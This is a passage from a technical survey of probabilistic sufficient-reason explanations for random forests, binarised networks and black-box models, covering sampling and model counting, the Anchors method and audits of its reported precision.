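The two Mushroom pairs have a more serious problem than their small samples. Of the 10,000 draws, 97.5% did not tie, which leaves about 9,750. The necessity estimates for "edible" used 1,380 samples, which is the number of draws that the forest classified as edible. The base rates are therefore

edible: 1,380 / 9,750 ≈ 0.14

poisonous: 8,370 / 9,750 ≈ 0.86.

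To pass Potyka and colleagues' 10% test, a reason for "poisonous" needs a precision above 1.1 × 0.858, or about 0.944. Foul odour passes easily, since 0.99 is 15% above the base rate. Both pairs fail because their estimated precision of 0.90 is only 5% above the base rate. Sampling error in the base rate cannot explain this, because the required precision stays above 0.92 throughout the base rate's margin of error. The program may not have applied the 10% test to pairs at all, since Potyka and colleagues' description of stage 2 mentions only the threshold δ.

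With such a high base rate, chance alone produces many pairs like these. A pair with no effect on the forest has a true precision of about 0.858, but its estimate from 98 samples exceeds 0.9 about one time in ten. *Mushroom* (1987), the dataset's page in the University of California, Irvine repository, lists 22 features with 126 possible values in total, counting "missing" as a value. If every value had its own yes/no column, there would be 31,500 ways to choose two columns and a value for each. Even if none of these pairs affected the output, about 3,000 would get an estimate above 0.9.

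The counts also let us reconstruct how foul odour relates to the forest's output:

| | Edible | Poisonous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foul odour | about 28 | about 4,954 | 4,982 |
| No foul odour | about 1,352 | about 3,416 | about 4,768 |
| Total | 1,380 | about 8,370 | about 9,750 |

As in the loan forest, the sufficient and the necessary reason have the same exceptions, here the 28 or so mushrooms that smell foul but are classified by the forest as edible. The table also shows that the necessary reason is of little use to someone who wants to eat a mushroom, since the forest classifies only 28% of the draws without a foul odour as edible.

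Poisonous mushrooms are much less common in the real data. *Mushroom Database* (1987), the dataset's documentation, lists 3,916 poisonous mushrooms out of 8,124, or 48.2%. (This is not the share of poisonous mushrooms in nature. The dataset describes hypothetical samples of 23 species from a field guide, and counts mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous.)

The difference probably arises mainly because the sampler can give a mushroom several odours at once. Each mushroom in the dataset has exactly one of nine odours (counting "none"), but the sampler flips a coin for each odour column. The sample counts confirm this, because about half of the untied draws (4,982) had a foul odour. If the sampler had picked one of the nine odours at random, only about 1,080 draws would have had one.

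A random draw therefore has 4.5 odours on average. Only 9 of the 512 possible combinations of the nine odour columns, or 1.8%, have exactly one "yes". If we also require exactly one of the 12 gill colours, an average of about 0.5 in 10,000 draws will be valid. So almost every estimate for this forest describes how it behaves on mushrooms that cannot exist.

Impossible combinations of odours also push the forest towards "poisonous". A longer version of *Mushroom Database* gives a rule that classifies 99.41% of the real dataset correctly: a mushroom is edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing, and its spore print is not green. The other six odours are signs of poison. When the sampler sets each column independently, at least one of these six appears with probability 63/64. The forest does not follow the rule exactly, or it would classify almost every draw as poisonous, but most draws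 contain several signs of poison.

Drawing one value for each original feature would remove the impossible mushrooms but would not reproduce the real base rate, because the real odours are not equally common. With nine equally likely odours and nine equally likely spore colours, the rule would classify 8/27 of mushrooms as edible, so about 70% would still be poisonous.

It would also mean that necessary reasons need their own base-rate test. If the sampler picks one of nine odours, "not foul" has a probability of 8/9 before we know the class. A necessity of 0.98 would then be only 10% higher, whereas in the reported experiment it is about twice the probability of "no foul odour".

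### Later ways to estimate precision

Later sampling methods fix some of these problems. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* starts from one given input and always fixes the features it is testing, so it rejects no samples. It treats the columns that encode a category as one feature, which avoids sampling mushrooms with several odours. Its encoding of the forest breaks ties by a fixed order of classes, so it doesn't have to discard them.

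It also takes the number of tests into account. The method chooses its sample size with Hoeffding's inequality and divides the allowed failure chance by the number of features, since it tests each feature once. For the 22 features of Mushroom, with ε = 0.05 and a total failure chance of 0.05, this gives

N ≥ ln(2 × 22 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,356

samples per test, or about 30,000 for a complete explanation. That is far fewer than a search through thousands of pairs would need, because the method looks for one reason for one decision and does not try to list every reason for a class.

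When exceptions are rare, it may be better to count them using the structure of the trees. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) does this for a related problem, measuring how sensitive an ensemble's output is to changes in the input. Its tool, XCount, encodes the ensemble as decision diagrams, splits the problem into smaller ones, and estimates how many different solutions they have in total. With the relative tolerance and failure chance both set to 10%, 99% of its counts were within 10% of the true value. XCount does not compute the precision of a reason, but a similar tool could estimate small failure rates that would take hundreds of thousands of random samples to measure.

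Estimating precision for real cases requires data as well as a forest. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) trains a random forest to estimate how often a decision stays the same when some features are fixed. The estimates approach the true values as the data grows, and the method also works for models that predict numbers instead of classes. Because the forest learns from real cases, the method doesn't need to generate impossible ones, such as mushrooms with four odours. However, its accuracy depends on how much data there is near the case being explained, whereas a sampler that draws random cells can always draw more.

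## Removing features one at a time with sampling or model counting

Estimates of precision can be used to search for a reason as well as to check one. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva describe a simple search that starts with all the values of one input and tries to drop them one by one. On most of the datasets they tried, the reasons it found were much shorter than exact ones.

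### The search

For an input with m features and a threshold δ, the search works like this:

1. Start with all m features fixed at the input's values.
2. Take the next feature and estimate the precision of the set without it.
3. If the estimate is at least δ, remove the feature for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after trying every feature once.

The search can also start from an exact reason, which a SAT solver usually finds quickly. An exact reason has precision 1, like the full input, but leaves fewer features to test.

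Because the m tests share the allowed failure chance γ equally, the true precision of the final set is at least δ − ε with probability at least 1 − γ. With δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this guarantees a precision of only 0.90. To guarantee 0.95 with the same probability, one can require every estimate to reach 0.95 + ε and choose a small ε. For the 22 features of Mushroom, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the number of samples per test from 1,356 to about 8,475.

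The guarantee covers precision but not length. If the true precision is close to the threshold, an estimation error can make the search keep a feature it could have dropped. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem for linear models by choosing the threshold at random. For other models, Bassan and colleagues describe guaranteeing minimality with approximate probabilities as an open question.

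A single pass can also keep a feature it could have dropped, even without estimation error. In the earlier example, it left {a, d} although {a} was enough. Starting from the exact reason {a, d} would have avoided this, because the search then drops d. Repeating the pass also works, but γ then has to cover more tests. On Mushroom, allowing for 22² tests instead of 22 raises the samples needed per test from 1,356 to 1,975.

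### Why the order matters

The loan forest refuses an applicant who has none of the four features. Here is the search for this applicant at δ = 0.7, with exact precisions and two different orders:

| Order | Value to drop | Precision without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | not b | 1 | drop |
| | not c | 1 | drop |
| | not d | 1 | drop |
| | not a | 9/16 | keep |
| Second | not a | 1 | drop |
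| | not b | 3/4 | drop |
| | not c | 5/8 | keep |
| | not d | 5/8 | keep |

The first order gives {not a}, which is an exact reason. The second gives {not c, not d}, which is longer and has a precision of only 3/4. Both are subset-minimal, so a second pass would remove nothing more. Once the search has dropped "not a", it cannot add it back. The choice of starting point can have the same effect, since a search that starts from the exact reason {not b, not c, not d} can never reach {not a}.

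Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva therefore use sampling to score the features, and try to drop those with the lowest scores first. In earlier work on single trees, Izza and colleagues scored each feature by how much precision the starting set loses without it. This often helps, but not for the applicant above. Removing any one of the four values from the full input loses no precision, so all four scores are zero. Scoring each value by its precision alone would work better here, because "not a" has precision 1 and the others each have 5/8. But that score would miss features that matter only in combination.

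### Counting with random parity constraints

The search can estimate precision by sampling, as in the previous section, or by writing the forest as a logical formula and estimating how many solutions it has.

The formula has a variable for each tree and class, which is true when the tree votes for that class. Conditions taken from the tree's paths link these variables to the features. For every rival class, another condition requires the original class to get more votes than the rival, or at least as many if the tie rule favours the original class. Once the fixed feature values are added, the formula's solutions correspond to the completions that keep the class. The total number of completions can be computed exactly by multiplying together the number of values each free feature can take. The precision is the number of solutions divided by this total.

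Counting the solutions exactly is infeasible for a large formula, so Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva use a program called ApproxMC, which *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) introduced. Its main idea is to count a small random share of the solutions and scale up:

1. Pick a random subset of the variables and flip a coin. Depending on the coin, require an odd or an even number of them to be true. This is a parity constraint.
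2. Add more parity constraints until few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver to list them all.
3. If there are k constraints, multiply the number of remaining solutions by 2ᵏ.
4. Repeat with new random constraints and take the median of the results.

This works because each solution has a 1/2 chance of satisfying a random parity constraint. As *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) explains, any two solutions also satisfy it independently. ApproxMC relies on a SAT solver that handles parity constraints efficiently.

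The loan forest approves seven of the eight completions of {a}. Suppose the random constraint is that an odd number of b and c must hold. Four of the seven satisfy it, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8. If the constraint had required an even number, three would remain and the estimate would be 6. The two estimates average to the correct count of 7, but each is off by a seventh because so few solutions are left.

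Larger groups give better estimates. If the constraints leave n solutions on average, the standard deviation of that number is at most √n. By Chebyshev's inequality, a group with expected size 4/ε² is within a fraction ε of that size at least three quarters of the time. For ε = 0.05, this means listing about 1,600 solutions. The median misses this range only if at least half of the runs do, so its chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of runs. Dividing γ among the features therefore adds only a few runs per test.

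### When the stronger guarantee matters

Sampling guarantees an additive error, so the estimate is within ε of the true precision p. Approximate counting guarantees a multiplicative error:

p / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × p,

with probability at least 1 − γ. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva call this the stronger guarantee and recommend counting when a reason must be about 99% precise. But the two guarantees are almost the same for high precisions, as these ranges for ε = 0.05 show:

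| True value | Estimate by sampling | Estimate by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 | 0.943 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.476 to 0.525 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.0095 to 0.0105 |

The search accepts only sets with high estimates, so the top row is the relevant one. In that row, neither method can distinguish a precision of 0.99 from one of 0.95 unless ε is much smaller.

The multiplicative guarantee would be far more useful if the program counted the completions that change the class. At a precision of 0.99, these make up 1% of completions. Even with ε = 0.1, the estimate would lie between 0.91% and 1.1%, which determines the precision to within about 0.001. By the Chernoff bound, sampling needs about 111,000 completions to estimate a 1% failure rate this well. For model counting, Chebyshev's inequality requires groups of only 400 solutions, but a SAT solver can take a long time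 to find them under parity constraints.

### Results for random forests

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva tested the search on forests for 17 datasets with δ = 0.95. They used sampling, since early tests had shown that the two estimators give similar results for thresholds up to 0.97. Lengths, precisions and times are averages per explanation:

| Dataset | Features | Exact length | Relaxed length | Precision | Seconds for relaxed reason |
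|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| agaricus | 22 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 3.78 |
| compas | 11 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 5.40 |
| heart-c | 13 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 6.59 |
| kr_vs_kp | 36 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| lending | 9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| mofn_3_7_10 | 10 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
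| mushroom | 22 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 0.97 | 2.30 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| recidivism | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 1.75 |
| segmentation | 19 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 | 4.07 |
| tic_tac_toe | 9 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| twonorm | 20 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| vote | 16 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.98 | 1.16 |

Across the datasets, the average length fell from 8.4 features for exact reasons to 4.0 for relaxed ones. Relaxation shortened reasons most where the exact ones were long. Six datasets had exact reasons with more than nine features on average, and none had relaxed reasons that long.

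For the other 11 datasets, exact reasons were already fairly short, so shortening them further may not be worth the loss of certainty. For naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate evidence from each feature, Izza and colleagues used a rule that would also suit forests. They set a target of nine, seven or four features and relaxed an exact reason only if it was longer than the target.

Parity5+5 shows that relaxation can also fail when exact reasons are fairly long. The dataset has ten yes/no features, and the class depends on whether an odd number of five particular features are "yes". The other five are irrelevant. If we fix four of the relevant features and choose the fifth at random, both classes are equally likely, so the precision is 1/2. It is also 1/2 with fewer of them fixed, and reaches 1 only when all five are. So for a classifier that follows this rule, no threshold between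 1/2 and 1 can shorten the reason. The forest's exact reasons averaged 6.8 features instead of five, so it had evidently not learned the rule perfectly. Relaxation reduced the average only to 6.4, probably by removing some of the irrelevant features.

The other dataset with little improvement, mofn_3_7_10, has a different explanation. Its rule accepts an input if at least three of seven relevant features are "yes". An exact reason for an accepted input needs three features fixed at "yes". Fixing two gives a precision of 31/32, because the input is rejected only if the other five are all "no", so relaxation saves one feature. An exact reason for a rejected input needs five features fixed at "no". Fixing four gives a precision of only 7/8, so relaxation saves nothing.

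Some of the large reductions are harder to interpret because the exact reasons were minimal but not necessarily the shortest. The ionosphere forest, for example, may have shorter exact reasons. The completions were also uniform, so the precisions don't measure how often the reasons hold for real cases. Some precisions may be high only because the class is common, but the published results don't include the base rates needed to check. Three features are surely easier to read than 21, but the experiments had no human participants, so we don't know whether these explanations help anyone to understand or check a decision.

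A second series of runs tested how much the starting point matters by beginning with a larger set, containing every feature that occurs in at least one of the exact reasons found for the input. For the ionosphere forest this set had 33 features on average, yet the search again ended with 2.9. The final lengths for 14 of the 17 datasets were within 0.3 of those in the table, but the average rose from 3.2 to 5.0 for adult and from 4.4 to 8.1 for twonorm. One exact reason seems to be the better starting point, because the larger set can lead to longer results and collecting the exact reasons for it took up to 230 seconds on average, for soybean.

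### Results for binarised neural networks

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva tried approximate counting on binarised neural networks instead of forests. The weights and internal signals of such a network can only be +1 or −1, so each neuron's output depends on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold, a condition that a logical formula can express directly.

Each network distinguished two handwritten digits in black-and-white images. The threshold was 0.99, with 100 images per network and a limit of 600 seconds per explanation:

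| Digits | Pixels in exact reason | Pixels in relaxed reason | Seconds for relaxed reason | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 | 11 |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 126 | 0 |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 29.3 | 12.5 | 150 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 29.6 | 12.6 | 169 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 118 | 0 |
| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 88 | 0 |

The relaxed reasons were 35% to 65% as long as the exact ones, but took minutes to compute instead of about half a second. The free pixels were random, so the precision of 0.99 applies mostly to noisy images rather than real digits.

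Counting may not have been necessary here. Suppose a search starts from an exact reason with 29 pixels. With ε = 0.005 and γ = 0.05 for the whole search, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 141,000 samples per test, or 4.1 million in total. A small network can process images in large batches, so sampling may well be competitive with counting.

Faster counters could also change the comparison. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a counter designed for binarized networks, which also produces a certificate that a separate program can check. Of 960 test problems, it solved 169 more than a general-purpose certified counter did. The older tools could complete and check only 41 of the 960 counts within the time limit. On the problems that both sets of tools could certify, the new ones were 218 times as fast on average. The test problems concerned the networks'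 robustness to changes in the input, but computing explanations requires the same kind of count.

### Comparison with the smallest reasons

For single decision trees, we can check how much longer the search's reasons are than they need to be, because exact counting is easy and a constraint solver can look for the smallest relaxed reason. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva made this comparison on eight datasets at δ = 0.9, using sampling for their own search. The average lengths differed by at most 0.2 features, and the search was faster on all eight datasets. For a tree trained to recognise letters, both methods averaged 7.7 features, but the search took 0.25 seconds and the solver took 16.35.

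In earlier work, Izza and colleagues checked whether locally minimal reasons for trees were also subset-minimal. At a threshold of 0.95, an average of 99.8% were subset-minimal across seven datasets. The lowest share was 96.4%, for the adult dataset at a threshold of 0.90. For decision diagrams, which resemble trees but allow branches to rejoin, the share was at least 94.6% in every test.

Some of the solver's results may not be true minimums. For the letter data at δ = 0.90, the longest of the supposedly smallest reasons had 12 features, while the longest locally minimal reason had 10. This is impossible if both methods explained the same inputs correctly. Such an error would make the search look slightly better than it is, but it probably matters little because the average lengths are so close.

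More importantly, we can't tell from any of this how close the forest results are to the smallest possible reasons. The high share of subset-minimal reasons for trees may not carry over to forests, because a tree's decision depends only on the features along one path and a forest's does not. Even if it did carry over, a subset-minimal reason is not always the smallest. In the loan example, {not c, not d} is subset-minimal but twice as long as {not a}.

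### Alternatives to removing one feature at a time

Two papers from 2026 avoid both one-at-a-time removal and the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, look for a short list of weights that reproduces the model's output on samples near the input. They limit the list to k features and choose the weights together, so there is no order to get wrong. The explanation's failure rate is at most

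(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × (average error of the weights on the samples' distribution),

where σ controls how closely the samples cluster around the input. With five features, the factor is 32 for uniform samples but only 1.9 for σ = 2. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for explanations of a small neighbourhood.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for the set of at most k features with the highest average precision over all inputs. They allow any frequencies for the feature values but assume that the features are independent. They break the classifier into a weighted sum of simple patterns, each involving certain features, and search for the patterns with large weights.

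The new method is well suited to rules like the one in parity5+5, because the whole rule is a single pattern with a large weight, so the search can find all five relevant features together. A greedy search that adds one feature at a time gets no guidance there, because the average precision stays at 1/2 until all five are present. In experiments on neural networks, the new method found the best set more often than a greedy search, especially for larger k. But it finds features that matter across all inputs, so it does not replace a short reason for one decision.

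## Searching when the model is a black box

The removal search can estimate precision just by running the model, so it also works for a black box, a model that one can query but not inspect. A bank that licenses a credit-scoring model from another company might be in this position. Anchors, the best-known black-box search for short reasons, instead adds conditions one at a time. In a small user study, its rules helped people predict a model's decisions accurately. But Anchors estimates a rule's precision on the kind of inputs it samples, and the precision can be much lower on others. Later methods have stronger guarantees, but some of these hold for most inputs rather than all, and others are useful mainly close to one input.

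### How Anchors builds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that the given input satisfies and under which the model predicts the same class with probability at least δ. An anchor is therefore a δ-sufficient reason, and they set δ to 0.95. They prefer the anchor with the highest coverage, the probability that a random input satisfies its conditions. In the loan forest, {a, d} covers a quarter of all inputs.

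The search works like this:

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Extend every rule kept so far by one more condition that is true of the input, in all possible ways.
3. Keep the ten extended rules with the highest estimated precision.
4. If any of them reaches δ with enough confidence, remember the one with the highest coverage.
5. Repeat from step 2, ignoring rules that cover no more than the best anchor found so far, until no candidates remain.

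Keeping several rules at once is called beam search. With only one, a bad early choice would be permanent.

For the approved loan applicant with a steady income and a long credit history but no guarantor or property, the single conditions have precisions of 7/8 for a, 1/2 for d, and 3/8 each for "not b" and "not c". None reaches 0.95. In the next round, {a, d} has precision 1 and no other pair reaches 0.95, so the search returns {a, d}.

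Each estimate requires running the model, and Anchors uses most of the runs on the candidate rules that are hard to rank. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull runs the model once on a random input that satisfies the rule. The reward is 1 if the class stays the same and 0 otherwise.

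An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it samples from the rule with the highest estimate and from whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when the other rule's upper limit is at most ε above the first rule's lower limit. If two rules have estimates of 0.90 and 0.88 and a third has 0.40, a few samples are enough to rule out the third, and the rest go to the other two. Beam search uses a version of the algorithm that finds the ten best rules.

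The guarantee covers the choice made in each round. With probability at least 1 − γ, the worst rule kept is at most ε less precise than the worst of the true top ten. Ribeiro and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. This tolerance is wide, but to count as an anchor a rule still has to pass a separate test, in which the search keeps sampling until the rule's confidence interval is entirely above or below δ.

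The search does not guarantee a short rule. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives the example of a model that checks whether two particular yes/no features differ. Those two features together are an exact reason for every decision, but any single feature has a precision of only 1/2. As with the parity5+5 rule, a search that adds one feature at a time gets no guidance and may add every irrelevant feature first. With 100 features and random tie-breaking, a beam of ten misses both relevant features in the first round about 81% of the time.

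Decisions near a boundary also lead to long rules. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model gives a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for this prediction has nine conditions.

### The user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. They compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear model to the black box's outputs near the input and shows the largest weights. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course.

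Two tasks used tables of data, one about income and one about whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Participants saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and then a second. They predicted the model's output for ten new cases before the first explanation and after each one. Everyone used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. The remaining tasks used a model that answers questions about an image, with 20 questions before and after the explanations.

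Participants could answer "I don't know", and the instructions were to make a prediction only when very confident. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of predictions that were correct, and the second is the percentage of cases for which people made one:

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 / 79.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 100.0 / 43.1 |
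| Rearrest | 83.1 / 63.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 97.8 / 24.6 |
| First image | 61.5 / 39.8 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 93.0 / 31.9 |
| Second image | 68.4 / 30.8 | 76.3 / 54.2 | 98.9 / 27.3 |

Anchors made people more accurate on three of the four tasks, mainly because they knew when a rule did not apply. Participants also took between a third and two thirds as much time per prediction as they did with LIME. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

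But people given anchors made far fewer predictions than people given LIME explanations. On the income task, people with one LIME explanation were right about roughly 61% of all cases and wrong about 28%, while people with one anchor were right about 43% and wrong about none. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong guess would do serious harm. On the rearrest task, LIME users were just as accurate with one explanation and made more than twice as many predictions. With a second explanation, however, their accuracy fell to 72.9%, while accuracy with anchors stayed at 95.8%. On the income task, a second anchor lowered accuracy to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% for LIME.

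The study is good evidence that people can use short rules with clear conditions. It did not compare anchors with longer exact reasons, so it doesn't show how much people gain from relaxation itself.

### Checking the reported precision

An anchor's precision is always an estimate when the model is a black box. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked these estimates in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019) on models that they could also write as logical formulas. They trained small binarised neural networks, with about 25 neurons per layer, on three of the datasets that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. They ran Anchors on 300 inputs from each dataset and used approximate model counting to measure the precision of each rule.

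Anchors reported an average precision of just over 0.99. The counts were much lower:

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Implied precision | Average gap, nearby inputs | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| lending | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

"Nearby" inputs satisfy the rule and differ from the original input on at most half of the other features.

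Narodytska and colleagues report average gaps rather than the share of rules whose precision fell below 0.95, but the averages imply a minimum for that share. On the adult dataset, at least 32% of the rules must have fallen short, even if each of those had a precision of zero. If we assume, more realistically, that no rule had a precision below 1/2, the minimum is 67% on adult, 47% on recidivism and 20% on lending.

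The counts contain errors too. The settings guaranteed only that each count was probably within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, which is far too loose to confirm these gaps. In practice, the counter's errors were around 4%. A precision is the ratio of two counts, so errors of that size could move a figure of 0.65 by about 0.05, which is too little to explain a gap of 0.34.

### Sampling error or different inputs

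Anchors could have reported too high a precision because it drew too few samples, or because it sampled different inputs from those in the audit. The second reason probably explains most of the gap on the adult and recidivism datasets.

If Anchors' test against the threshold works as intended on the inputs it samples, at most 5% of its rules have a true precision below 0.95 on those inputs. Even if that 5% had a precision of zero, the average would be at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Sampling error could therefore explain at most 0.09 of the gap, which is 0.34 on adult and 0.25 on recidivism. On lending the gap is only 0.13, so sampling error might explain most of it.

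The test may work less well than this, because a search that tries many rules has many chances to accept a bad one. But Ribeiro and colleagues also checked their rules on held-out real cases, and the average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7% for every combination of dataset and model. They used the same three datasets, but their models were logistic regression, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Neither paper measured the same rules on both kinds of input, so the split between the two causes is an estimate.

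Anchors and the main audit used different inputs. For tabular data, Anchors fixes the conditions in the rule and copies the other feature values together from one row of a validation dataset. The main audit gave equal weight to every combination of feature values, which for the adult dataset includes people who are both "never married" and "husband".

This gives Anchors a good defence, because a rule that holds for 96% of real cases is useful for predicting them, even if it often fails on people who can't exist. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) found that over 99% of anchors had at least one counterexample on two datasets, and over 80% on two others. These figures do little to weaken the defence, because an anchor is allowed some exceptions and the search for counterexamples covered every possible input. *Eliminating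 The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excluded inputs that contradict background knowledge about the features, and the share of anchors without a counterexample was then mostly above 60%.

However, the defence doesn't cover every failure. Ignatiev and colleagues ran Anchors on a model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, it returned the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Birds also fit the rule, so it probably fails for many real animals, unless the model mistakes birds for reptiles.

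The audit of nearby inputs is also hard to dismiss completely, because Anchors is meant to explain a model's behaviour around one input, and the gap on the adult dataset was still 0.20 when only that input's neighbours were counted. Some of those neighbours were presumably impossible too, though. The most useful fix would be to state which inputs a percentage refers to, as in "96% of cases like those in our records".

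### What happens with text

The default sampling method for text is much less realistic. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) found in *A Sea of Words* that the official code replaces each word outside the rule, with probability 1/2, by a placeholder for an unknown word. The original paper described replacing words with similar ones to keep the sentences coherent.

To separate the definition of an anchor from the quality of the search, Lopardo and colleagues analysed an exhaustive version that considers every possible set of words. It selects the shortest set with a precision of at least 0.95, breaking ties by highest precision.

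One of their results concerns a model that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}, as one would hope. Now suppose that the review contains "very" m times and the rule fixes only "good". The class changes only if the sampler removes every "very", so

precision of {good} = 1 − 1/2ᵐ.

When "very" occurs four times in the review, the rule {good} has a precision of 0.9375, which is below the 0.95 threshold, so "very" has to stay in the rule. With five occurrences the precision rises to 0.969 and "very" is dropped, although the model still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with 100 runs of the official program. The search is correct, because {good} is 0.95-sufficient for these samples, but the sampler almost never produces a review without "very", so the rule can't show that the word matters.

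For linear models, they proved that when the text is long, the exhaustive version uses only words that support the decision and adds them in order of influence. A word's influence is its weight in the model times a factor that is larger for rare words. This order resembles the ranking that Subercaseaux and colleagues use for linear models with yes/no features.

The real program follows this order less closely. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the most influential words on three sets of reviews, using a similarity score that runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical sets). The average score was between 0.32 and 0.69 for all positive reviews, and between 0.59 and 0.82 for those where the model was less than 75% confident. When the model is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the program picks among them more or less at random. It can even include words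 that the model doesn't use, which the exhaustive version never does.

### A guarantee for most inputs

Blanc and colleagues designed a black-box search that guarantees a precise reason of limited length for most inputs. It assumes yes/no features and equally likely inputs. Let C be the length of the shortest exact reason, averaged over all inputs. For a random input, with probability at least 1 − γ, the search returns a δ-sufficient reason whose length is at most a polynomial in C, 1/(1 − δ) and 1/γ. This limit does not depend on the total number of features, and the search runs in polynomial time.

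The algorithm approximates the model with a decision tree and uses the features tested on the input's path as the reason. The whole tree might be far too large to build, since a full tree of depth 30 has about a billion leaves. The path for one input has only 30 tests, so the algorithm computes only that path.

To choose each test, the algorithm uses noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when we take a random input and redraw each of its features with a small probability p. It picks the feature that lowers this number most when fixed. This solves the earlier example of a model that checks whether two features differ. With p = 0.1, each feature flips with probability 0.05, and the output changes if exactly one of the two relevant features flips:

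noise sensitivity = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

Fixing either relevant feature lowers it to 0.05, while fixing any other feature leaves it at 0.095. The relevant features can now be distinguished from the others, even though fixing either one alone does not change precision.

If the tree rarely disagrees with the model, most paths give precise reasons. Suppose the two disagree on 0.1% of inputs. Leaves where they disagree more than 5% of the time can then contain at most 2% of inputs. If we also exclude the 0.1% of inputs that the tree gets wrong, at least 97.9% of inputs have a path with a precision of 0.95 or more. By a theorem of Clifford Smyth, a fairly shallow tree exists whenever exact reasons are short on average.

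This doesn't contradict the proofs that short relaxed reasons are hard to find. Those proofs apply to algorithms that must succeed on every input, including specially constructed ones, and they compare the length of the algorithm's answer with that of the shortest relaxed reason for the same input. Blanc and colleagues allow their algorithm to fail on a share γ of inputs, and they compare the length of its answers with the average length of exact reasons. The algorithm checks a reason's precision by sampling before returning it, so on a difficult input it should usually return nothing instead of a bad reason.

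The guarantee is much weaker because it is relative to exact reasons. In the vote of 25 trees, the shortest exact reason for every input has 13 features, so C = 13. Seven features can be enough at δ = 0.95, but the theorem does not guarantee a reason shorter than 13. The polynomials are also enormous. If exact reasons have five features on average and the tree may be wrong on 10% of inputs, the bound on its depth is 25 billion times a constant. A later step in the proof cubes the depth. Blanc and colleagues report no experiments, so we don't know how long the reasons would be in practice. They suggest the structure of random forests might allow better guarantees.

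### Short lists of weights

Koriche and colleagues give a guarantee for every input, but for a different kind of explanation, the list of at most k weights described earlier. The weights must reproduce the model's exact output for the input being explained. This constraint is called anchoring, but it is unrelated to Anchors' rules. Features count as +1 when present and −1 when absent.

Weights can show the direction and size of an effect, which a set of features cannot. In one example, a model gives a customer an interest rate of 8%, and the weights show that her low debt lowers the rate by 3 points and her short credit history raises it by 11.

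They distinguish two kinds of error:

- **Relevance error** is the average error among inputs with the same weighted total as the original. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that get a different class.
- **Fidelity error** is the average squared difference between the weighted total and the model's output, divided by four, over all sampled inputs.

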